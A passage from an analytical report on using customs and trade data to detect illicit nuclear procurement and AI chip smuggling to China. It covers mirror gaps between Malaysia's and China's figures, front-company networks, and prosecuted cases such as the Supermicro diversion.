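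*Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks*, also from PNNL, criticises the usual practice of judging each record separately, because a buyer can split a programme's needs into many unremarkable orders. Its researchers instead drew each network as a graph, with companies as points and shipments as lines between them. They estimated how many changes would turn one graph into another, a measure called edit distance. Two networks with different company names but the same pattern of trade would have a small edit distance. *Identifying Signatures of Illicit Nuclear Trafficking* (White, Lewis and McNeil, 2015) compared a PNNL algorithm with human analysts, using non-sensitive examples. PNNL's *Trade Data Analysis* lists uses that its methods can help with, including detecting sanctions evasion and abnormal shipments, but names no nuclear purchase uncovered by these methods.

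Nelson, a former IAEA trade analyst, proposed a model for customs services, which have the export control numbers that outsiders lack. For each controlled good, the service would collect records of past exports declared as controlled, along with records of uncontrolled exports under the same HS codes. It would then train a random forest to distinguish the two groups by quantity, weight, value, code and destination. Unlicensed shipments that resembled the controlled ones would be candidates for inspection.

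Controlled goods are rare, which makes it harder to train a model to recognise them. In 2018 only 2.7 per cent of American exports by value left under a licence. If the share of transactions were similar, a model that labelled everything uncontrolled would be right about 97 per cent of the time without finding any controlled goods. Nelson's remedy is to create artificial examples that lie between similar real ones. From two controlled transducers priced at $900 and $1,100, for instance, the software might generate a third at $1,000.

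Nelson presented this as a theoretical exercise and did not run it on real shipments, so it produced no leads to confirm. The controlled exports in the training data come from companies that declared them properly, and a smuggler's shipments, with a falsified value or description, may not resemble them. The model seems more likely to catch exporters who did not know they needed a licence, and Nelson suggests using it to find companies to train.

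### Why most alarms would be false

A test can make few errors and still produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Let *p* be the share of shipments that are illicit, *s* the share of illicit shipments that the test catches, and *f* the share of legitimate shipments that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged shipments that are really illicit is then

$$P(\text{illicit} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

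A hypothetical test screens a million shipments, catching 95 per cent of the illicit ones and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. No real system is known to perform this well on nuclear trade.

| Illicit shipments | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 1 per cent |

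The middle row may be too optimistic. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) reports an estimate that smuggling networks sent fewer than one in a thousand of the enquiries received by a large European maker of vacuum equipment. This company sells goods that centrifuge plants need, so the proportion in general customs data is probably much lower.

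Arterburn and colleagues screened a weekly batch of shipments with software that searched for listed companies. Analysts judged only two of the 46 flagged shipments to be false alarms, meaning that some other company had made the shipment. This apparent exception shows that the software matched names well, but not how many of the remaining 44 shipments went to or near a nuclear site.

*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025), a study of goods controlled under a different treaty, applied several methods to 100,000 trade records and marked 1,288 shipments as high priorities for customs review. At the same rate, analysts screening 4.3 million records would have about 55,000 shipments to review. They can shorten the list by raising the threshold, as they must to end up with 50 leads, but they will then miss more illicit shipments.

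A second check helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first check's. In that case, a second test of the same quality would narrow the flagged shipments in the middle row to about 900 real cases and 100 false ones. In practice the errors would probably overlap, since both tests might flag an honest trading firm that is small and new, has no website and imports an odd mix of goods.

Combining evidence about a buyer can work better than examining each transaction alone. In October 2006 a Pakistani trading company sent the vacuum manufacturer's sales agents in Germany, the Netherlands and France the same request for pumps and repair kits. It also sent the German office a second list, and two days later a company in Dubai sent that list to the offices in Germany and Singapore. Such items are often uncontrolled, and an agent who saw only one request would have had little reason to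 worry. The manufacturer's central export control office received all the enquiries and noticed the repetition, so it told the agents not to supply the goods and informed the authorities. No goods moved, so the episode would not have appeared in customs data.

### How a Pakistani network changed its names

Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions* describes a network that kept supplying Pakistan after the United States identified two of its main companies. Pegasus General Trading, in the United Arab Emirates, had been sending dual-use goods to a company in Islamabad called NESTACC since at least 2014. In March 2020 the Commerce Department put both on the Entity List. It accused Pegasus of trying to obtain American goods for Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear programme and of giving officials false information when they checked on the end use.

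Trade between the two continued until July 2021, but by then replacements had appeared on both sides.

| Date | Supplier in the Emirates | Buyer in Islamabad |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | The US lists Pegasus | The US lists NESTACC |
| May 2020 | Odyssey General Trading obtains a business licence | |
| September 2020 to January 2021 | Odyssey makes at least five shipments | NESTACC receives them |
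| From April 2021 | Odyssey becomes the main supplier | Genesis Technical Consultancy Services receives more than 80 shipments |
| February 2022 | The US lists Odyssey | Genesis remains unlisted |
| March 2022 | Taantu General Trading registers as a company | |
| July to December 2022 | Taantu makes more than 40 shipments, and Odyssey only three | Genesis receives them |

The import records suggested each change of supplier. For a year Odyssey was Genesis's only source, and Genesis was Taantu's only customer in the available data. Software could search for a new company that sells to a single buyer and starts just as that buyer's old supplier goes on a government list. PNNL's graph comparison would measure something similar, since the names changed but the pattern of trade stayed much the same.

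Other records linked the companies. Farman Panah, the registered manager of Pegasus, held shares in Odyssey. G.Q. Mirza, who owned NESTACC, was an executive at Genesis, and the two companies were in the same building. Taantu's website used the same Pakistani internet address as the websites of NESTACC, Odyssey and Genesis. Without these links, an analyst might have taken Odyssey for a competitor that gained business when Pegasus got into trouble.

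There is strong evidence that one group of people was behind the changing names, but weaker evidence of where the goods went after Islamabad. NESTACC's customers included Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and Khan's old laboratory, but the Wisconsin Project concludes only that some of the goods may have reached such organisations.

The network had about 17 months between Odyssey's first recorded shipment and its addition to the Entity List, and Taantu registered less than a month after the listing. In June 2023 neither Taantu nor Genesis was on the list. The Wisconsin Project recommends identifying the individuals behind such companies, because the companies were far easier to replace than Mirza was.

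BIS's *Pakistan due diligence guidance* describes how two other intermediaries repeatedly tried to buy American goods for Pakistan's unsafeguarded nuclear programme. Techcare Services was in the Emirates, and UEC had addresses in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. In March 2025 the US government listed six more Pakistani companies for contributing to the programme (Federal Register, 2025).

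Outsiders could follow Mirza's companies because commercial services sell Pakistani import records that name buyers and suppliers. Arterburn and colleagues speculate that better data and software may one day make it impossible for a proliferator to escape detection. But they expect that some governments may restrict access to their trade records or publish less detail, and Pakistan could do either.

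## What do customs figures show about where AI chips go?

Customs figures show that most of the world's AI chips have gone to the United States and a much smaller share to China. They also suggest a large indirect trade into China through Malaysia, although differences in record-keeping could explain some of the apparent flow. Searches for individual diverted shipments have found ones worth less than 1 per cent of the value missing from Malaysia's figures.

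### From TSMC's wafers to a server rack

After TSMC makes the silicon for an AI chip, usually in Taiwan, it joins this to stacks of fast memory in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. The memory comes mainly from South Korea and enters Taiwan under the HS code for memory chips. If TSMC both makes and packages the silicon in Taiwan, the AI chip doesn't appear in customs records until something containing it leaves the island.

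Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer mounts eight of these chips on a board and sends the board to a factory in Mexico, which builds it into a server for a data centre in Texas. Taiwan records an export of a computer part, and Mexico records an import. When the factory ships the finished server, Mexico records an export of a computer and the United States records an import. The chips have crossed two borders under two codes, and their value counts twice in any total of world imports.

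| What crosses the border | Likely HS code | What else travels under the code |
|---|---|---|
| A packaged chip | 8542.31, processors and controllers | Processors for phones, cars and household appliances |
| A board or accelerator card | 8473.30, computer parts and accessories | Ordinary motherboards, cases and cooling fans |
| The same board or card, classed differently | 8471.80, other computer units | Graphics cards for video games |
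| A server | 8471.50, processing units | Office computers and general-purpose servers |

The totals depend on which of these codes analysts use. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips and gives world imports of $304 billion in 2023. That figure includes processors for all other kinds of machines but leaves out AI chips imported already mounted on boards. For servers, the paper uses 8471.80, with imports of $35 billion. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, and warns that the sum may be too high because it includes non-AI products, or too low because it leaves out some AI products.

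Exporters and importers also disagree about which code fits. The totals below sum the Federal Reserve's monthly figures for trade between Taiwan and the United States from January to July 2025.

| HS code | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $27.6 billion | $19.1 billion |
| 8471.80 | $8.8 billion | $32.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $23.0 billion | $9.6 billion |
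| All three | $59.4 billion | $61.5 billion |

The totals differ by about 3 per cent, but Taiwan's figure for 8471.80 is nearly four times the American one, most likely because Taiwanese exporters classify accelerator cards as computer units and American importers classify them as parts. If an analyst compared only that code, $24 billion of exports would seem to be missing from the American figures, though almost all of it is included in the American total.

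### What prices and routes add

Unit price distinguishes AI servers from ordinary ones better than the customs code does. Eight H100s alone cost $272,000 at their release price, while most ordinary servers cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

In *No Red Flags*, an article for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) applied this test to servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia. They divided value by quantity and found an average of $350,000 to $450,000 per unit. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than the average for American imports. They accept that the customs code covers general-purpose servers, which China can buy freely, but conclude that a meaningful share must be AI servers.

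That conclusion is sound for the value of the goods but weaker for the number of machines. At invented prices of $450,000 for an AI server and $10,000 for an ordinary one, a mixture with 77 per cent AI servers averages about $350,000 per unit. But customs officers may count a whole rack as one unit. One $3 million rack and six ordinary servers average about $437,000 per unit, although only one of the seven units contains AI chips. AI hardware makes up nearly all the value in both mixtures.

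A price filter can also miss real cases. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline gives the value in Singapore dollars. The servers were worth 52.9 million ringgit (about 12.7 million US dollars), or roughly $176,000 each. A search for servers above $350,000 would have missed all of them. A search by code might have missed them too, because the papers described them as "computer components".

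An indirect route is another clue. Taiwan is much closer to China than Malaysia is, so a Taiwanese company selling an ordinary server in Shanghai has little reason to ship it through Kuala Lumpur. But factories in Malaysia also assemble servers, and distributors may keep stock there for the whole region. An indirect route combined with a high unit price is much better evidence than either alone.

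### Few makers, but identical goods

Nuclear parts are in one respect harder to find in trade statistics than AI chips. Controlled pressure transducers come from many makers and are hard to distinguish from the cheap gauges that share their customs code. An AI server costs hundreds of times as much as a transducer, and nearly all the leading AI chips depend on one manufacturer.

That concentration lets analysts estimate the world's supply of AI chips without customs data. Epoch AI estimates how many advanced wafers, how much CoWoS packaging and how much high-bandwidth memory the leading chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Such estimates are useful in export licensing. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, American policy on exports of the Nvidia H200 requires evidence that sales to China will not reduce the production capacity available to American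 customers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a separate dataset that tracks shipments and computing capacity by designer, but nothing similar exists for pressure transducers.

Analysts who have a figure for total supply can try to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for worldwide. Nanos and colleagues say they have consistently counted more AI chips leaving the countries that make them than they can find in data centres outside China, and they take this as evidence of smuggling. The gap is suggestive, but the missing chips may not be in China, because companies do not announce every data centre and some chips sit in warehouses until a building has power.

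Smuggled chips are also harder to spot in trade records than nuclear parts. A tube with the dimensions of a P2 casing can look suspicious wherever it is going, but a smuggled AI server is identical to one that a bank in Singapore bought lawfully. Only the destination or the user makes the sale illegal, so customs data can show that goods are probably AI servers without giving any reason to think anyone broke the law.

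### How import records become national shares

The most ambitious use of customs data so far is an import database that Epoch AI released in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises its finding that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The Chinese share includes chips made in China, which the database adds from production data because they don't cross a border.

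In simplified form, an estimate of this kind for one country looks like this:

$$C = \frac{(M - X)\,a}{p} + D$$

Here *M* is the value of imports under the chosen codes, *X* the value re-exported, *a* the share of the remaining value that is AI hardware, *p* the price of one H100-equivalent and *D* the capacity the country makes itself. In an invented example, a country imports $10 billion of servers and parts and re-exports $2 billion. If AI hardware is 80 per cent of the rest and an H100-equivalent costs $25,000, the country has gained 256,000 H100-equivalents from imports. With the same customs figures but an AI hardware share of 60 per cent, it has gained 192,000.

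The price can matter even more than the share of AI hardware, because it differs between countries. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with American limits on sales to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s in total capacity, before the United States restricted them in April 2025. That is about $82,000 for each H100-equivalent, more than twice the release price of an H100. An analyst who applied the H100's price to China's imports would have estimated their capacity at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

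Total import values also give a very different picture. Under the Federal Reserve's three codes, the United States accounted for about 40 per cent of world imports in the first seven months of 2025, and China and Hong Kong for about 25 per cent. The codes include ordinary computers, and goods that pass through Mexico or Hong Kong are counted more than once, which makes the final destination's share look smaller. Correcting for these problems explains much of the difference between 40 per cent and Epoch AI's figure of 72 per cent, although the periods do not match exactly. Epoch AI's national shares are estimates built on customs records.

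Another assumption is that chips stay in the last country to record their arrival. If a server enters Malaysia openly and leaves under a false description, the calculation still counts it in Malaysia. This error is unlikely to change the overall ranking. Epoch AI's median estimate of all smuggling through 2025 is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, so even if the calculation missed every smuggled chip, correcting it would raise China's share by only a few percentage points.

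Hong Kong raises a similar problem. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that companies were storing about 600,000 H200s there while waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports to the mainland. An H200 performs 8-bit operations at the same rate as an H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Counting it as Chinese would noticeably increase China's total, although the chips were not yet in use on the mainland.

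Customs data are least useful for checking the part of the estimate that covers China's own production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of computing capacity in China after official Nvidia sales paused. An error in the estimate of Huawei's output would therefore change China's share considerably but the American share very little.

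These results agree fairly well with *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which added up the performance of known clusters in 2025 and put the United States at about 75 per cent and China at 15. The Federal Reserve notes that the cluster data cover only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity and are especially incomplete for China. Both methods are incomplete, but their errors are mostly different and they give the same ranking and nearly the same American share, so the broad picture is probably right. The difference between 10 and 15 per cent for China is well within the possible error of either method.

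A chip's location also doesn't show who owns it. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. That figure is close to the 72 per cent located in the United States only by coincidence, since these companies run data centres in many countries and other firms own chips in America.

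### China's $3.8 billion and Malaysia's $0.6 billion

Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a large mirror gap between the two countries' figures. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China:

$$\text{mirror gap} = \$3.8\text{ billion} - \$0.6\text{ billion} = \$3.2\text{ billion}$$

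Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. An exporter who wants to send restricted American chips to China has a reason to deceive Malaysian customs officers, particularly since Malaysia began requiring permits for such shipments in 2025. The Chinese importer has less reason to lie, because selling the chips inside China is legal. The exporter could therefore declare a server as "components" in Malaysia, while the importer declares it as a server in China.

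One innocent explanation is that import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values usually do not. Even if these added 10 per cent, a high estimate for goods as valuable as servers, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion in China's figures.

Timing also has only a small effect over two years. Servers that left Malaysia in late December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's total for the period. At the average rate of China's recorded imports, two weeks of trade was worth about $70 million. Longer delays, such as storage in Hong Kong, would mostly have the opposite effect, because the goods would have left Malaysia but not yet appeared in China's figures.

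Differences in valuation could matter more. Malaysia might record the original buyer's price and China the resale price. *Diversion and resale* suggests that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Doubling the value of the recorded Malaysian exports would explain another $0.6 billion.

| Explanation | Assumption | How much of the gap it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Freight and insurance | 10 per cent of the export value | $0.06 billion |
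| Timing | Two weeks of extra arrivals | About $0.07 billion |
| Resale price | Double the export value | $0.6 billion |
| Still unexplained | | About $2.5 billion |

The remaining explanations have no such limits. If Malaysian exporters record goods under a code for parts and Chinese importers record the same goods under a code for servers, comparing servers alone will show a gap that disappears when the codes are added together. Taiwanese and US figures under 8471.80 differed almost fourfold without anyone hiding anything. The Malaysian and Chinese figures differ more than sixfold, so classification would have to be even less consistent to explain the whole gap, but it could explain a good deal of it. Comparing Malaysian and Chinese totals across all three computer codes would be a simple test.

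Re-exports and free-zone trade could also leave large shipments out of export figures. A free zone is an area where goods can enter and leave without entering the country's ordinary customs territory. Countries commonly leave goods in transit out of their trade statistics, and some treat certain free-zone trade the same way. If $2.5 billion of servers were only transferred between planes in Malaysia, or passed through a free-zone warehouse, Malaysia's export figures might correctly omit them. Even if the omission is correct, a restricted server that passes through a free-zone warehouse on its way to a Chinese buyer still needs American permission.

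The country-of-origin rule is the most complicated explanation. Nanos and colleagues point out that China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where exports are going. They calculate that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Both figures can be correct under each country's rules. If a server is made in Taiwan and sold to China through Malaysia, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan.

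The difference between those rules helps investigators find goods that reached China indirectly, but it makes the Malaysian gap harder to interpret. If China's $3.8 billion figure is also based on origin, it covers servers that China considers Malaysian-made. A server assembled in Malaysia, sold to a dealer in Singapore and then sold to China would widen the gap even if every customs form were accurate. The figure would also leave out Taiwanese servers that passed through Malaysia, so the indirect trade might be larger than the gap. If the Chinese figure is instead based on the last country of shipment, the origin rule explains none of the gap.

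Malaysia's export figures can help test whether sales through Singapore and Hong Kong explain the rest of the gap. If Malaysia exported much less than $2.5 billion of servers to those two places over the two years, such sales could not explain it.

The two totals are "consistent with" smuggling, to use the wording in Juniewicz's title, but they support little more than that. The high unit prices that Nanos and colleagues found make it more likely that the trade includes many AI servers, although prices rose most steeply in 2026, after the period of the gap. Nanos and colleagues put the value visible in public trade statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. That is over three times the Malaysian gap for the previous two years, but it covers more countries and relies on unit prices, so comparing the two sums doesn't show how fast smuggling through Malaysia has grown.

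Even if smuggling explains the entire gap, much more could have occurred outside it. At the H100's release price, $3.2 billion would buy at most 94,000 H100s, and fewer if it also paid for the rest of the servers. Newer chips offer more capacity for the money, but Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents. Chips could have reached China through other countries, or under descriptions that do not count as servers in either country's figures.

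The problem would have been too small to notice in Malaysia's total exports. Xinhua's *Malaysia's trade surplus hits record high in first 5 months* (2026) reports electrical and electronic exports of 382.89 billion ringgit, about $92 billion, from January to May 2026. At that rate, the two-year gap equals about five days of these exports.

### The 2025 surge from Taiwan to Malaysia

Taiwan's exports to Malaysia had attracted attention before anyone published the mirror gap. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that Taiwan sent Malaysia $3.4 million of computer systems in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. The trade reached a record $2.74 billion in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). It totaled $6.45 billion in the first four months of the year,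 compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

The percentages in headlines are less informative than the dollar values. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* compares April 2025 with 2023, when Malaysia bought very little of this equipment, so almost any serious data-centre project would have produced a huge percentage increase. The headlines also refer to GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI), but the reports on March's trade describe the goods as computer systems. The value for March is uncertain too. TrendForce gives $2.40 billion and Tom's Hardware $1.87 billion. Both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration, so the figures may cover different product groups, or one may be a later revision.

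Malaysia had good reasons to import more servers. TrendForce (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn began assembling server racks in Johor, next to Singapore, in 2023 and added a motherboard production line in 2024. The American server company Supermicro started shipping from its own Johor factory by the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. Such factories import boards and export finished racks, so they can raise Malaysia's imports without adding computing capacity to the country.

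Companies were also building data centres in Malaysia, where Alibaba Cloud opened its third in July 2025. Buyers may also have ordered early because the United States was about to introduce its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to many countries. Early orders would make April look exceptional even if demand over the whole year was ordinary.

All of these would produce the same surge as a smuggling ring that imported servers openly and sent them to China. A national total can also depend heavily on one company, which the national figures would not identify. Singapore's Megaspeed, for example, reportedly imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025.

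A better test is whether the country could have used what it bought. If Malaysia's $6.45 billion of imports were all AI hardware and all stayed in the country, they would need about 280 megawatts, assuming the same ratio of power to hardware cost as xAI's Colossus cluster. An analyst could subtract the equipment that went to Johor's factories and left again, then compare the power needed by the rest with the new data-centre capacity that had power. If that capacity fell far short, there would be reason to look for diversion, while a close match would make diversion less likely without ruling it out.

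The mirror gap also suggests that most of the surge was not diverted by this route. Taiwan sent Malaysia about $11.3 billion of this equipment in 2024 and the first four months of 2025. Even if the entire $3.2 billion gap was Taiwanese equipment, it would equal only 28 per cent of that sum, and including exports from the rest of 2025 would lower the share further. This calculation covers only goods that China recorded as coming from Malaysia, so it excludes servers that went from Malaysia to a third country first.

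In March 2025 the Malaysian trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips to make sure that the servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). Aziz set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules. Checking individual shipments could show where the chips end up, which the monthly totals don't, but only if someone tracks the servers beyond the airport.

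### Fifty shipments worth $13.4 million

Shipment-level records can sometimes show the route a particular chip took. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner made an early attempt to trace chips this way in *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025). It used export records to find six shipments of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to two Chinese companies, with a combined value of $642,060. One route ran from Etron Vietnam to Suzhou Etron Technologies, whose names suggest a connection. According to the group, A100s had reached Vietnam from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan.

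C4ADS, which had earlier traced Pakistani buyers through their suppliers, combined Southeast Asian trade data with corporate records and Chinese government documents in *Covert Compute* (2026). It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of the chips in one eight-chip server.

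The $13.4 million is about 0.4 per cent of the $3.2 billion mirror gap, but the two sums overlap only in part. C4ADS included shipments from 2023, two other transit countries and deliveries to Hong Kong, while the mirror gap covers only trade between China and Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, as each country recorded it. The percentage would be smaller if C4ADS had counted only Malaysian shipments to the mainland in those two years.

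The other 99.6 per cent may not all have been innocent, because C4ADS counted a shipment only if the available records explicitly mentioned the chips. That makes each case more convincing, since the analysts did not have to guess from a customs code or an average price. But the method misses a smuggler who writes "computer components" instead. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade.

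C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts with companies that had no recognised credentials. The procurement records identify the institution that ordered the chips, which Malaysian customs records rarely do. But they do not show how the chips entered China, so C4ADS could not directly match the 56 chips to the 50 shipments. The count also covers only institutions that publish their purchases, and private AI companies do not need to.

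A single seizure can be worth almost as much as all the shipments C4ADS found. In October 2026, Malaysian authorities intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers being shipped from one Asian country to another, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The two cargoes seized in June and October were together worth almost $25 million, nearly twice the C4ADS total for three years. The papers for the October shipment described the servers as electrical components, so a search of trade records for Nvidia's name would probably have missed it.

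## What exposed the known chip smuggling cases, and how much was missed?

In the chip smuggling cases where the first clue is public, it usually came from a supplier, an informant or a customs inspection. Investigators mostly used export filings and bank records to reconstruct the schemes afterwards, by which time some had allegedly run for a year and a half or more. Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling through 2025 implies that about three-quarters of it had not come to light by April 2026, though the share could be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths within the estimate's range.

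### Supermicro's customer in Bangkok

The largest case concerns servers made by Supermicro. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three arranged for a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pass them on to China. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025, but they don't give a more precise figure for the whole period.

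Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to the Southeast Asian buyer. A logistics company then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. American export records for the first leg would have shown a manufacturer moving its products between its own sites.

Prosecutors call the buyer Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) uses unnamed sources to identify it as OBON, a Bangkok company, and names Alibaba as one of several final customers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON.

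The first known warning was in Supermicro's sales figures. Supermicro's revenue from Company-1 reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending in June 2024, and the rapid increase led Supermicro to audit the customer and pause shipments that October. OBON's imports under the code for AI servers fell steeply at the same time, according to records compiled by Big Trade Data, a commercial platform. The imports recovered in 2025 and climbed sharply in April and May, when prosecutors say the $510 million of servers went to China.

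These import records fit the indictment well, but they became incriminating only when compared with it. Before that, they would have shown a Thai company buying many servers, which was legal. Buyers across the region also had an innocent reason to buy quickly that spring, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect.

It would have been better to ask whether OBON could have used the servers. At the ratio of power to hardware cost in xAI's Colossus, $2.5 billion of servers would need about 107 megawatts, but the site OBON had announced in 2024 was a small data centre in Bangkok. The defendants apparently expected this question. Chang allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that the company had enough data-centre space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026).

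Supermicro audited the customer again in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of Supermicro's products. Switching a few on would have exposed them. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers. Epoch AI puts the customer's purchases at about 80,000 chips, or 10,000 servers with eight chips each. Even if all 2,107 servers had been real, they would have been only about a fifth of the total, although the auditors may not have visited every warehouse.

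Several days after that visit, the Commerce Department asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1. The timing suggests the audit contributed to the request, but the department may already have had information from elsewhere. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), the indictment dates the start of the scheme to around October 2023, about 22 months before the hold. Commerce officers did not inspect a warehouse until December 2025. Surveillance cameras had recorded Sun and another broker preparing dummies for the inspection.

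Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea makes it much more certain that the scheme existed, but not how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, while prosecutors say Chang is still at large in Taiwan. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive has said that nobody else at the company was involved.

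### The order that suppliers refused

Supermicro's checks worked better against outsiders. Prosecutors allege that three businessmen, Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, tried to buy servers for China by naming false customers in Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an October 2023 order for 750 servers worth $170 million, 600 of which allegedly contained restricted chips. The order failed, and so did a later attempt to buy 500 more.

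In January 2024 Supermicro questioned an order for 232 servers worth $61.8 million. According to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, it did so because the supposed Thai buyer was missing from the emails about the purchase and Zheng's company was based in China. Staff at the chip manufacturer, apparently Nvidia, were suspicious too, and Supermicro put the order on hold. According to The Daily Signal, the two companies told federal law enforcement about the attempt.

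The case resembles E.S. Harris's warning about the inverters for Pakistan. A customs search would have found nothing, because no servers moved. The authorities arrested the three men in March 2026, more than two years after the suppliers became suspicious. By then investigators had their messages, including one from March 2024 in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." English's lawyer declined to comment, and Kelly did not respond to Fortune. Nvidia said the failed orders showed that its checks worked well.

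A supplier's suspicion is good protection against unfamiliar customers, as it was in this case, but much weaker protection against senior colleagues. Supermicro refused a $62 million order, but if the charges against Liaw are true, one of its own founders was meanwhile helping a customer buy forty times as much. Sales staff at MKS Shanghai also got around the licensing rules from inside the company, by supplying the false end users themselves.

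### Pallets in New Jersey

In May 2025 a representative of an American logistics company told federal agents about 14 pallets of Nvidia hardware in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, agents visited the warehouse, watched people replace the Nvidia labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand, and detained the goods. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a Commerce Department agent, says the recipients thought an undercover agent had stolen the goods, and one of them offered $1 million to get them back.

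The agents were already investigating the network, so some earlier clue must have led them to the logistics company. Fox dates the start of the alleged conspiracy to November 2023, about 18 months before the agents found the pallets.

In *Criminal Complaint*, a second agent's affidavit, O'Neill (2025) explains why the paperwork was so unhelpful. The orders for moving the goods within the United States listed the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. The export filings described the goods as "adapters" or "contactor controllers". If the exporters declared the real value, software could have flagged it as far too high for adapters. If they declared a false value as well, neither the product code nor the price would have helped. The representative's photographs of opened boxes were much better evidence.

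One of the network's buyers, a Houston company, bought at least $60 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Neither agent names it, but the description fits Hao Global. The company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Epoch AI's figure for the case, taken from the plea deal, is 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. That many chips would cost $60.4 million at the H100's release price, which supports the identification.

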